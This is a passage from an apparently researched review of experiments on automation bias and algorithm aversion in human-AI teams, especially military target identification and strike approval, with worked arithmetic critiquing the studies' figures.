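The likely reason is that a display leaves the officer to interpret the facts. Suppose the truck program reports only the length of a vehicle and the heat of its engine. If the length is wrong, the officer may notice that it doesn't fit the other evidence, and must still put the facts together before deciding. If the program reports "launcher", the officer can agree without looking at any of the facts. People also have more reason to skip checking when the software is usually right. But at 60% reliability, the displayed facts are wrong so often that careful reasoning from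 them leads to bad decisions too.

Rovira and colleagues advised designers who cannot guarantee fully reliable recommendations to give people information instead, or tools for inspecting the raw data. However, a display of information saves less effort than a recommendation, and an overloaded officer may have no time to reason from it. The experiment also had only eighteen participants, too few to estimate how large the penalty would be in other settings. It does show that two aids with the same reliability can lead to different joint decisions, depending on how much of the decision they leave to the person.

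### Friend, foe or unknown

Soldiers sometimes have a second or two to decide whether a figure is an enemy. Mary Dzindolet and colleagues simulated a version of this problem in *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* (2001). They showed 91 college students 226 slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post in Oklahoma, and asked whether each contained a camouflaged soldier. Some students worked alone, and others had an aid that was right about 60%, 75% or 90% of the time.

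The researchers counted misuse, meaning too much reliance on the aid, and disuse, meaning too little. Misuse was more common than disuse, at 27% against 13%, whatever the aid's reliability. Some of the misuse may not have been automation bias. Camouflage is hard to see through, so a student who agreed with a wrong aid might have made the same mistake without it.

Two years later, much the same team reported the opposite error in the same kind of task. In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003), Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues found that students at first assumed the aid was reliable, but distrusted even good aids after seeing them make mistakes. Explaining why the aid might err restored the students' trust and made them rely on it more, even when that trust was unwarranted.

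So the same person can show both automation bias and algorithm aversion. An officer might trust a program too much, see it mark a tractor as a launcher, and then ignore it for the rest of the week. The result is also a reason not to assume that explanations will solve the problem. An officer who learns that the program confuses hay bales with missile tubes knows something useful about its errors, but may also start to feel that he understands the program and that it is therefore safe.

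*Trust and reliance on an automated combat identification system* (Wang, Jamieson and Hollands, 2009) tested a simpler remedy, telling people how reliable the aid is. The aid imitated a device that sends a signal to a target and waits for a friendly soldier's transponder to answer. An answer identifies the target as a friend, but if none comes, the device reports "unknown", and the target may be an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder is broken. Twenty-four people did the task without the aid and with it at different levels of reliability, and half of them knew the level.

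Participants who knew the aid's reliability adjusted their readiness to shoot more appropriately as that reliability changed. Across participants, belief in the aid's reliability correlated with trust, and trust correlated with reliance, but belief did not correlate directly with reliance. It is therefore risky for an army to assume that a soldier who can state the reliability figure will act on it.

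*Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) gives the standard rule for how far an aid's report should change a soldier's readiness to shoot. The rule comes from signal detection theory, which describes how people decide from uncertain evidence. If p is the probability that the target is an enemy given the aid's report, and shooting a friend is as bad as failing to shoot an enemy, the soldier should shoot when what they see is at least (1 − p)/p times as likely for an enemy as for a friend. If 80% of "unknown" targets are enemies, this ratio is 0.25, so the soldier should shoot unless the visual evidence favours a friend by more than four to one. If only 60% are enemies, the ratio is 0.67, and the soldier should hold fire when the evidence favours a friend by more than one and a half to one.

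Killing a friend is usually much worse than letting an enemy go. If it is four times as bad, the first ratio rises from 0.25 to 1, and the soldier should shoot only if the target looks more like an enemy than a friend. Soldiers therefore need to know how their commanders weigh the two errors, as well as how reliable the aid is. Bartlett and McCarley note that people shift their readiness in the right direction after an aid's report, but by less than the theory recommends. Wang and colleagues' participants did the same.

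*The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* describes one of the few experiments with soldiers, in which twelve of them used rifles with an identification aid and had their vision degraded. Neither poor vision nor the aid's reliability significantly changed how many threats they missed, though with only twelve soldiers, a real difference could easily have gone undetected. Using the aid also did not slow them down meaningfully, which surprised the researcher.

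### Good aids, used badly

People can waste an aid's advice even when the aid is accurate. In Bartlett and McCarley's experiments, the aid was right 93% of the time. Participants, 40 in the first experiment, looked at squares of blue and orange dots and judged which colour was more common. This was difficult because the colours split 52% to 48%. The researchers compared the results with seven mathematical models of how two judges might combine their answers.

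A person who is right 80% of the time alone, working with an aid that is right 93% of the time, would be right 86.5% of the time by tossing a coin whenever the two disagree. Always accepting the aid's judgment would give 93%, and weighting both judgments ideally would give about 96%, if their errors are independent. Bartlett and McCarley compared people's performance with seven accounts of how people might use an aid, and found that it was closest to the two least efficient and well short of the ideal.

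In these experiments, people did about equally well whether the aid gave a plain answer or also showed the strength of its evidence. This gives little support to the last section's suggestion that a program could help by showing how confident it is. Earlier studies had mixed results on whether graded warnings help. People may need practice in using a confidence figure, and a 45-minute session gives them little.

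### Practising with an aid that fails

If people misjudge an aid because they have seen it only at its best, trainers could let them see it fail. A psychology laboratory in Berlin tested this with engineering students who ran the simulated life-support system of a spacecraft. An aid raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and suggested a repair. The students could check its diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, gas flows and graphs. They also had two small tasks to keep them busy.

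Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, first taught 24 students to find and manage faults by hand. In a second session, the researchers warned all the students that the diagnostic aid could fail. Half of them then practised with an aid that worked perfectly. For the other half, the aid failed to respond to two of ten faults, and the experimenter made sure they found out. In the test that followed, the aid handled the first nine faults correctly, missed the tenth, got the next two right, missed the thirteenth and misdiagnosed the last.

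The practice greatly reduced errors of omission. Among students who had only heard the warning, 80% overlooked the first fault that the aid missed, compared with 18% of those who had practised with misses. The practised group had also been checking the system more often while no alarm was sounding, at about 19 clicks a minute against 14. The warned group learned from the first miss, and only 22% of them overlooked the second, which nearly closed the gap between the groups.

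But the practice did not reduce errors of commission. When the aid named the wrong fault, 74% of the students carried out the wrong repair, and the two groups did so about equally often. The practice had taught students that the alarm could fail to sound, but not that the diagnosis could be wrong. In an earlier experiment in the same laboratory, students who had practised with false diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not monitor the system more closely when the aid was silent.

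People don't stop trusting a whole system because one part of it has failed. This is good news in a way, but it means more work for trainers. Officers who practise rejecting hay trucks that the program has wrongly marked as launchers may get no better at finding the launchers it has missed. Their course would need to include both kinds of failure, and it would not cover faults that the trainers hadn't thought of.

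A fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had called up every reading they needed to refute it, but they either did not take in what they saw or did not let it change their minds. A rule that officers must open the original picture before approving a target would not prevent this kind of mistake. Checking did generally help, though. Students who caught the wrong diagnosis had looked at 89% of the relevant readings during the earlier faults, compared with 49% for those who followed it.

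The size of the effects is uncertain because only 23 students remained in the analysis after one exclusion, with about ten in each group, and each student received the wrong diagnosis only once. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, varied how long people had worked with an aid before it failed and whether they had already seen a failure. They also found that failures affected people's later behaviour more than time spent with the aid did.

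The main review of this research, Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), appears more pessimistic. It concludes that simple practice does not overcome complacency (monitoring a machine too little) and that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Both problems affected experts as well as novices, and automation bias affected teams as well as individuals. The Berlin results fit this conclusion if "prevent" means "eliminate", because even the practised students made errors. They also suggest that ordinary practice achieves so little because people who spend hours with a working aid mostly learn that it works.

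### When a better model makes a worse team

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, tested how a team performs when an update changes where its AI fails. Online workers played a game in which an AI recommended whether products on an assembly line were defective. Players could accept its advice or do extra work to find the answer themselves, and wrong decisions carried a large penalty. The AI's mistakes followed a pattern that players could discover. Partway through, an update made the AI more accurate overall, but the teams' performance fell if the new version made mistakes where the old one had been right.

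Some arithmetic with the truck program shows how this happens. Suppose that 80 of every 100 pictures are taken in daylight and 20 at night. The old version gets every daylight picture right and every night picture wrong. The officer has noticed this, so they accept its answers for daylight pictures and judge the night pictures alone, getting 80% of those right.

| Version | Right by day (of 80) | Right at night (of 20) | Program alone | Officer's decisions, old habits |
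|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 80 | 0 | 80% | 96% |
| New, with new daytime errors | 68 | 20 | 88% | 84% |
| New, without them | 80 | 8 | 88% | 96% |

Both updates raise the program's score by eight points. The first lowers the team's score by twelve points, because the officer still accepts all the program's answers by day and ignores them at night, when the program is now perfect. The second does not lower the team's score. An officer told about the changes could do better with either update. Accepting every answer from the first would bring the team to 88%, which is still below the 96% possible with the old version.

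Bansal and colleagues measure compatibility as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. It is 85% for the first update (68 of 80) and 100% for the second. They also proposed training new models with an added penalty for errors the old model did not make. This gives up some accuracy for compatibility, and developers can choose how much accuracy to give up. When they retrained ordinary models on more data to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and credit risk, the updated models often made errors that the old ones had not.

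The experiment gave players a simple pattern to learn and quick feedback to learn it from. Officers in the field may never understand a program's errors so clearly, and if they don't, an update would do less harm. But the better an army trains its handlers, Wood's term for people who know their system closely, the more it stands to lose from a careless update.

### What 106 experiments found about working together

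*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest synthesis so far. It covers 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that reported how well people, the AI and the two together performed. The experiments yielded 370 effect sizes. Each is the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores, which makes results from different tasks comparable.

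On average, people working with AI did clearly better than people alone, with an effect size of 0.64, but worse than the better of the two partners alone, by 0.23, so the combination did not achieve complementarity.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. In one experiment, on sorting pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and both together 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and both together 69%.

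Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves and when to trust the machine. This would favour experienced analysts with a modest program over novices with an excellent one. The explanation is plausible but not proven, because participants' skill did not vary at random across the 106 experiments. Experiments with skilled participants may also differ from the others in the task, the time allowed or how the AI presented its advice.

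This finding, that people gained from AI weaker than they were, is compatible with the 70% threshold. Wickens and Dixon related the benefit to how often the aid was right, while Vaccaro and colleagues related it to whether the aid was better or worse than its user. An AI that is right 73% of the time is above the threshold even if its user is right more often.

The 0.64 is the more relevant figure for an army that agrees with Asaro that a person must make the final choice, and the loss of 0.23 matters if the army would consider letting the machine decide.

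The kind of task also mattered. Combinations had losses on decisions, such as classifying an image, and did significantly better on creative tasks, such as writing a text, although only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026) reviews the same contrast and attributes the losses partly to people rejecting good advice or accepting bad advice, and partly to their skills declining when they hand over their work. Approving a target is a decision, while drafting a course of action is closer to creation, so evidence about one may not apply to the other.

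Most of the AI in these experiments is now outdated, but newer experiments with large language models, which answer questions in ordinary language, have repeated some of the findings. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where to seek care. Working alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a control group that used whatever sources it liked. Users often left out important details or missed the correct suggestion in the conversation.

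In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of instruction in using AI. Each doctor worked through six cases with advice available from a language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. Doctors with sound advice scored 84.9%, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. No group worked without AI, so the experiment does not show whether the flawed advice was worse than none. The general course in AI did not protect the doctors from specific errors, much as the warnings in Berlin had not protected participants there.

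The models in both experiments are much weaker than those of late 2026. Stronger models will give wrong advice less often and may ask better questions. They will also outperform people at more tasks, and if the pattern in Vaccaro and colleagues' data persists, adding a person will lower accuracy in those tasks.

### Students, small rewards and scheduled errors

Most participants in the military simulations were students. This may not matter much for a task like clicking on tanks, and Monfort and colleagues argued that their task required no military experience. It matters more when experience would supply information the aid lacks, and in those cases the experiments may underestimate what a soldier would contribute.

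The stakes were also low. Participants in the spacecraft simulation received €40, and the online workers who searched for tanks received $3. Real danger could make people check more carefully because a mistake may kill someone, or check less because they are tired and have only seconds. Experiments with small rewards can't show which effect is larger, and ethics committees would rightly reject an experiment with real danger.

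The largest difference between these experiments and war may be that the researchers chose the error rate and therefore knew it. Wang and colleagues could tell people the aid's true reliability, but an army that takes a program to a new country doesn't know it. Scripted errors also tend to occur at random or on a schedule, whereas a real program is likely to fail on a whole class of cases, such as every truck under snow. Clustered errors could be easier to notice than scattered ones, provided that somebody eventually learns the correct answers, which the experimenter can always supply in a laboratory.

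### Proposals for learning together

In nearly all these experiments, the person adapted to a machine that stayed the same. Some researchers want both to adapt, an approach usually called co-learning. The truck program, for example, might select the pictures that are hardest for it to classify and send them to the officer to label. Tong describes this technique, active learning, as a way to use an expert's time where the model learns most from it. The program's explanations would also show the officer where it is likely to fail.

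Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, turned the idea into a set of equations. Their model tracks the person's expertise, the AI's competence, their shared picture of the situation, the person's trust, the person's mental workload and the authority the AI holds. Each rises or falls with the others. Authority, for example, changes at the rate

k₁ × trust + k₂ × shared awareness − k₃ × uncertainty.

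The researchers applied their model to an imaginary cyberattack on air-defence computers in a coastal city, where planners had to weigh the military advantage against the risk of cutting off hospitals. The AI began somewhat less competent than the officer, at 0.40 against 0.50 on a scale the researchers devised. With their starting values, the formula gives 0.45 × 0.40 + 0.35 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.18, so the AI gains authority at first. During the first half hour of the simulation, the officer and the AI learned from each other and trust improved. Then uncertainty made trust collapse faster than the oversight rules could reduce the AI's authority in an orderly way, and the expected military advantage turned negative.

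The simulation had no human participants, and the modellers chose its equations and weights. The advantage fell partly because the model assumes that giving the AI more authority increases the advantage, which an experiment would have to test. The simulation is more useful as a list of what to measure, and researchers could test whether trust collapses in real planning staffs as it did in the model.

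Co-learning also has the problem that Bansal and colleagues identified, since a program that learns from its user keeps changing. A co-learning system would need some limit on new errors, or frequent warnings about them. Maathuis and Cools cite a simulated search-and-rescue experiment in which structured co-learning helped people understand their robot partner better but did not necessarily improve the team's performance.

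## Experiments with cadets and serving soldiers

By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding set of norms that the United States announced in February 2023. Under the declaration, states should train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and to "mitigate the risk of automation bias". In May 2025, a United Nations group of experts on lethal autonomous weapons included a similar call in its provisional text. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* cites both documents as signs of growing concern, but neither passage covers the other error, algorithm aversion.

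Governments made these commitments on the assumption that soldiers tend to trust machines too much, but few researchers had tested soldiers at the time. Most of the newer studies found little automation bias, and several reported the opposite error, trusting the machine too little. These results depend heavily on what the researchers counted as an error.

### Aircraft identification at West Point

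*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. The cadets will become Army officers when they graduate. The study compared them with 702 members of the public who had done the same task in a nine-country survey in 2022. To make the groups similar, it included only members of the public who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

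Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy. A guide showed them three features to check: the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They practised on five aircraft without a time limit and learned after each one whether they were right. In the next ten rounds, they had ten or seven seconds to decide, and parts of the aircraft were hidden. In the five easier rounds, they could still see enough to work out the answer.

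After giving a first answer, participants usually received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could then keep or change their answer. The adviser either had "undergone extensive testing and training" on such aircraft or was "still undergoing testing and being trained". A random draw determined whether the advice was right. In about one round in nine, participants got no advice and could not change their answer.

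| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Changed answer after advice, all sources | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Changed answer, "trained" source | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer, source "being trained" | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Changed answer, AI | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Changed answer, human analyst | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, easier rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |

The paper's summary tables show overall rates of changed answers of 14% for cadets and 23% for the public. These are about twice the rates in the other count, so the comparison between the groups is more reliable than the absolute figures. By either count, cadets changed their answers less often than the public. They also responded to the description of the adviser's training, which made almost no difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated and suggest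 that military education may be the reason, though they say they cannot prove it.

### A label without information

The researchers randomised whether the adviser was correct, regardless of how they described its training. The "trained" algorithm and the one "still being trained" were therefore both right about half the time, which is no better than chance on a question with two possible answers.

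The label nearly doubled the cadets' readiness to change their answers, although the advisers' accuracy stayed the same, so their trust did not follow accuracy. This was not foolish, because they had no reason to doubt the label. The result shows only that cadets listen to claims about testing, which is a good habit if the claims are true. If a contractor exaggerated how well it had tested the truck program, these cadets would be easier to mislead than the public, who ignored such labels.

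When advice is worthless, the simplest good policy is never to change an answer. Someone who is right 77% of the time and receives advice that is right 50% of the time would have to follow correct advice more than three times as often as wrong advice to break even. Cadets changed their answers less often than the public did, whether the advice came from a human or an AI. The experiment therefore cannot separate good judgment about machines from a general reluctance to change one's mind, which would reduce accuracy with an aid that was right 95% of the time.

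The two groups also differed in skill. The public scored 52% in practice, barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to accept advice from a supposedly well-tested system. Some of their 9.0% may therefore reflect sensible decisions that happened to turn out badly. To account for the difference in skill, Kahn and colleagues used a statistical model of the easier rounds in which the AI was wrong. After adjusting for practice scores, age, sex, beliefs about AI and knowledge of it, they estimated that cadets followed the wrong advice 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%.

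The gap remained after the adjustment, which is evidence in the cadets' favour. However, five practice rounds measure skill poorly, because a person who guesses every time will get at least four right nearly one time in five. The adjustment therefore probably removed only part of the difference in ability.

In the model, people's background in AI also did not significantly predict whether they followed wrong advice, which gives little support to the idea that knowing about AI protected the cadets. The cadets differed from the public in other ways, too. They all attended one American academy, West Point, 72% of them were men, compared with 43% of the public sample, and they took the test three years later. Kahn and colleagues argue that the delay matters little because recognising an aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology. But trust in an algorithm might depend on it, and 14%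 of the cadets answered both quiz questions about AI correctly, compared with 0.3% of the full 2022 sample. Testing civilian students in the same month as the cadets would have shown how much of that difference came from West Point.

### How many cadets really rejected good advice?

Kahn and colleagues reported that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. They concluded that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups, and that whatever protected cadets from automation bias did not protect them from algorithm aversion. The number of trials casts doubt on these figures.

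The analysis by Kahn and colleagues appears to include rounds in which the cadet and the AI already agreed, although a person can reject advice only if it contradicts their first answer. Four of the nine versions of a round involved AI advice, so 236 cadets playing five easier rounds each should have produced about 524 rounds with AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9). Because the advice was randomly right or wrong, it should have contradicted the cadets in only about half of these, but the analysis covered 516.

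The number of supposed rejections supports the same conclusion. If half of the 516 rounds came with correct advice, that is 258 rounds, and Kahn and colleagues counted aversion in 229 of them. For all of these to be real rejections, the cadets' first answers must have been wrong in all 229. They would then have been right at most 11% of the time, compared with 77% in practice. In most of the 229 rounds, the cadet must have started with the right answer and kept it when the AI agreed.

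A rough correction counts only the rounds in which correct advice could have helped the cadets. If their first answers were right 77% of the time, they already agreed with the correct advice in about 199 of the 258 rounds, and they rejected it in about 30 of the other 59, or half. If their first answers were right only 70% of the time, they rejected helpful advice about 63% of the time. Both rates are high, but they do not prove aversion, given how poor the AI's advice was.

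The same correction gives about 80% for the public if their first answers were no better than in practice. But that assumption would also mean that they followed wrong advice more readily than correct advice, which is unlikely, so their first answers had probably improved since the practice rounds. The study therefore leaves open whether cadets were as averse to good advice as the public. The 3.9% and 9.0% have a similar problem, because they include rounds with correct advice, in which nobody could follow wrong advice. The adjusted figures of 8.3% and 18.2% are better because they leave those rounds out.

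Kahn and colleagues could not measure errors of omission, and they note that some people may have kept their answers because they trusted themselves rather than because they distrusted the AI. They also argue that armies should take aversion as seriously as automation bias, citing the crew of the USS Vincennes, who overrode a correct identification of an airliner.

### A little knowledge of AI

The public sample came from a larger study by Horowitz and Kahn (2023), *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They gave the aircraft task to 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. They also scored each person's background in AI, using two quiz questions and measures of how much the person had heard about AI and used it.

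Horowitz and Kahn expected reliance on AI to rise and then fall with knowledge of it. People who know nothing about AI would be wary of it, those who know a little would overestimate both the technology and their understanding of it, and those who know a lot would see its limits. This resembles the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners are overconfident because they don't yet know what they are missing. As predicted, the estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice rose from 20% for people with the least background in AI to 25% for those in the middle, then fell to 16% for those with the most.

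If differences in AI knowledge cause the pattern in the curve, a short course on AI could do harm by moving soldiers from the wary low end to the overconfident middle. But the researchers did not assign people different amounts of knowledge, so other differences between the groups may explain the pattern. The evidence for the fall at the upper end also comes from relatively few people, since three-quarters of respondents scored below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1.

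The curve also includes all changed answers, so someone who corrects a wrong answer on the AI's advice counts the same as someone who abandons a right one. A less prominent result is more relevant to joint decisions. Among people who had done badly during practice, Horowitz and Kahn looked at the changes that corrected a mistake or caused one. Corrections made up about half of these changes for people with little background in AI and nearly 70% for those with more. People who knew more about AI therefore appeared to be better at telling good advice from bad, whether or not they accepted more of it.

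The cadets did well in practice, and their response to the AI's label may come from being good at the task rather than from military education. In the nine-country data, people with perfect practice scores changed their answers about 20% of the time for the "trained" AI and 16% for the one still in training, while people with low scores hardly distinguished between the two.

### Israeli personnel and a replica of a targeting system

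In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky used a task closer to approving an air strike than identifying aircraft by their wing tips is. They rebuilt the interface and functions of an AI system that a military uses for targeting, and tested the replica in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially where a strike would cause high collateral damage.

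*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes an experiment in which participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers rather than software. Giving participants more detailed information eliminated the gap. The team found no evidence of automation bias, although Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations. He does not say how large the gap was, so its practical importance is unclear.

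The finding challenges an assumption common among legal scholars, and strengthened by press reports of very quick approvals in Gaza, that officers will approve whatever a machine recommends. Because the study used many military participants and a realistic screen, it is better evidence of how soldiers regard such software than any experiment with students.

But the researchers compared the software with human officers, whereas automation bias and algorithm aversion both depend on how accurate the software is. Suppose officers approve 90% of the strikes that human analysts recommend and 80% of those that a program recommends, but only 60% of the program's targets are genuine and the officers cannot tell which. They trust the program less than they trust the analysts, but still too much. Comparing the approval rates would show only algorithm aversion, and the automation bias would become visible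 when someone counted the wrongly approved strikes.

The effect of collateral damage can also be explained without aversion to AI. Suppose destroying a real launcher is worth 10 units, and harm to bystanders counts as 2 units in one case and 8.5 in another. An officer who weighs the two should approve the strike if the chance that the target is real exceeds 20% in the first case and 85% in the second. If the officer believes that human reports are right 90% of the time and the program 80%, both are reliable enough for the first strike, but only human reports are reliable enough for the second. The officer will then approve fewer strikes based on AI reports than on human reports only when many bystanders are at risk, much as the participants did. This would show aversion to AI only if the officer underestimated the program's accuracy.

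For the same reason, an officer who is more willing to approve a strike does not necessarily have better judgment. Suppose the truck program recommends 100 strikes, 80 on launchers and 20 on hay trucks. The table shows an officer who cannot tell them apart, and two ways an added explanation might raise approvals.

| | Launchers approved (of 80) | Hay trucks approved (of 20) | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|
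| No explanation | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Explanation that reassures | 72 | 18 | 90 |
| Explanation that exposes errors | 72 | 4 | 76 |

Both explanations reduce the officer's apparent aversion. The reassuring one produces the larger rise in approvals, but six of the additional approvals are for strikes on hay trucks. This danger is real, because Dzindolet and her colleagues found that explanations could restore students' trust in an aid that did not deserve it. To learn which kind of explanation the replica offered, researchers would have to plant wrong targets among the recommendations and count how often people approved them with and without the explanation.

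Officers' aversion to individual recommendations may also do little to limit the total number of strikes. Shereshevsky, drawing on work with the legal scholar Yuval Shany, imagines a traditional process that finds 100 lawful targets a year and an AI system that generates 50 a day. If officers approved only one in ten of the system's targets, they would still approve 1,825 a year. Shereshevsky presents this argument as theory, and he considers scale the more serious risk.

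### Labels on a gunner's screen

The Australian Army funded an experiment in which participants could see the possible target for themselves. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues recruited 81 trainee officers in 2024 for *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*. Each played a gunner using a remotely controlled weapon to protect a patrol 500 metres away. They watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds each and could shoot by clicking a mouse. Their orders allowed them to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

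In some clips, a person came out of a cabin with a rifle or a camera. In others, a person walked past with a gun or a phone. The researchers added text labels to some of the clips to imitate image-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. The correct decision was to shoot anyone with a rifle or gun and spare anyone with a camera or phone.

The first 54 participants saw clear clips, and the labels made no significant difference to their decisions. The researchers suspected that these participants could see too well to need help, so they darkened and blurred the clips for the other 27. The labels still made no significant difference.

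| Label | Correct decisions, clear clips | Correct decisions, blurred clips |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.6% | 69.4% |
| None | 78.2% | 66.7% |
| Wrong | 75.9% | 72.2% |

The paper presents these percentages as results for the cabin clips alone, but they average exactly to its totals for all clips.

The experiment detected no effect, but with so few participants it could have missed one large enough to matter in war. In the blurred round, 27 participants made 324 decisions, or about 108 for each kind of label. The difference in accuracy between two labels therefore has a margin of error of roughly 12 percentage points, and more if one person's decisions resemble each other. A wrong label could have lowered accuracy by several points without the experiment detecting it.

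Participants made most of their mistakes with the camera, which had an unusual shape. When a person in military clothing had a wrong label, the researchers' model estimated a 94% chance of a correct decision if the person held a rifle and 32% if they held a camera. In the blurred clips, the figures were 87% and 20%. Participants would have shot most of the people with cameras in these cases. Correct labels could have been most valuable in the camera clips, where they could warn participants against killing someone who posed no threat. The analysis did not estimate the labels' effect in those clips separately, so it cannot show whether correct labels prevented anyone with a camera from being shot.

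Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues nevertheless suggest that participants hesitated to shoot. They report that in clear clips, participants were right 96% of the time when they should have held fire, but only 69% of the time when they should have fired. That cannot be right, because participants shot most of the people with cameras, when they should have held fire. The figures make sense if 96% of participants' decisions to hold fire were correct and 69% of their decisions to shoot were correct, which would suggest that they shot too often.

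Several features of the experiment encouraged participants to ignore the labels. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues note in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* that the briefing had warned participants that labels could be wrong. They also suggest that people trust their own eyes, which they have relied on all their lives, over an unfamiliar technology. Many participants reported that they stopped trusting the labels after noticing the first mistake, as the students studied by Dzindolet and her colleagues had. Participants also had plenty of time to look, and some found the clips too slow.

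In the blurred clips, 38% of participants said that correct labels had helped them and 45% said that wrong labels had hurt them, but the labels had no detectable effect on accuracy. Participants were also overwhelmingly confident in their decisions even when they were wrong, and more confident with blurred pictures than with clear ones. This is a problem for joint decisions because people who don't know when they are likely to be wrong cannot choose to use the machine's advice only in those cases.

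### What senior officers say they would trust

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. These officers are potential future generals and admirals, who will have more say than cadets over which systems a military buys. He used a conjoint experiment, which shows people imaginary products with randomly varied features and estimates how much each feature affects their ratings. In Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, he reports nearly 100 usable responses and notes that the sample does not represent the US military as a whole.

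Each officer read nine scenarios about a large war in which the US Army adopts a new AI technology. The scenarios varied in nine features, including the technology's purpose, precision and autonomy, how many civilians it killed and soldiers it saved, and who regulated it. The officers rated their trust on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

Average trust was 0.70 for the most precise technology and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 for systems that shared control with a person and 0.59 for fully autonomous ones. Officers also trusted AI more for collecting intelligence than for strikes, and international regulation raised trust by about 0.09 compared with no regulation. Whether China, Russia or an ally had adopted the same technology made no clear difference to trust.

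Civilian deaths had the largest effect. Moving from the lowest to the highest number of deaths reduced trust by 0.31, almost three times the effect of precision. Lushenko defines trust as a decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably. But a weapon can kill many civilians while performing as designed, so the officers seem to have been rating whether they approved of its use as well as whether it would work. That is reasonable, but it makes the ratings a poor measure of automation bias or algorithm aversion.

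One officer commented that strike systems that leave no human to hold accountable should have precision above 95%, a standard that evidence could show a system meets. Another wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." Taken literally, this is algorithm aversion, since no level of accuracy would be enough. But the officer also accepted that AI would be a big part of the future, and might rely on it heavily in practice.

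In November 2023, Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which prepares students at civilian universities to become officers. They trusted AI more than the senior officers did. They were also more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly when these contributed most to the mission. This seems at odds with the caution of the West Point cadets. One possible reason is that Lushenko's cadets learned from the scenario that the inaccurate system would help win the war, whereas the West Point cadets had only their own view of an aircraft.

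### Why the studies point to different errors

The studies seem to contradict each other less once it is clear what each compared.

| Study | What participants did | Compared with | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and colleagues | Kept or changed an answer | The right answer, and the public | Little automation bias, much aversion |
| *Black Box Warfare* | Approved or refused a strike | The same choice with human intelligence | Aversion |
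| Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues | Shot or held fire | The right decision, with and without labels | No significant effect |
| Lushenko | Rated their trust | Other imaginary systems | Conditional trust |

Only the West Point and Australian experiments scored decisions against a known correct answer, and in both, the machine's advice was wrong as often as it was right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. An army would normally field a much more accurate system than those in the experiments. Its users would have less reason to grow suspicious, so these experiments may understate automation bias in the field.

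The experiments also differed in how much effort it took to disagree. Cadets at West Point had already answered and could reject the advice by keeping their answer. The Australian gunners only had to look at the screen. In the Berlin spacecraft simulation, refuting a diagnosis meant opening a series of readings, and most students carried out the wrong repair. Rejecting advice takes less effort when people already have an opinion than when they have to form one. An officer reviewing a long list of targets found by software has to form an opinion on each, so rejecting one takes more effort, unless a rule lets the officer refuse a target without explaining why.

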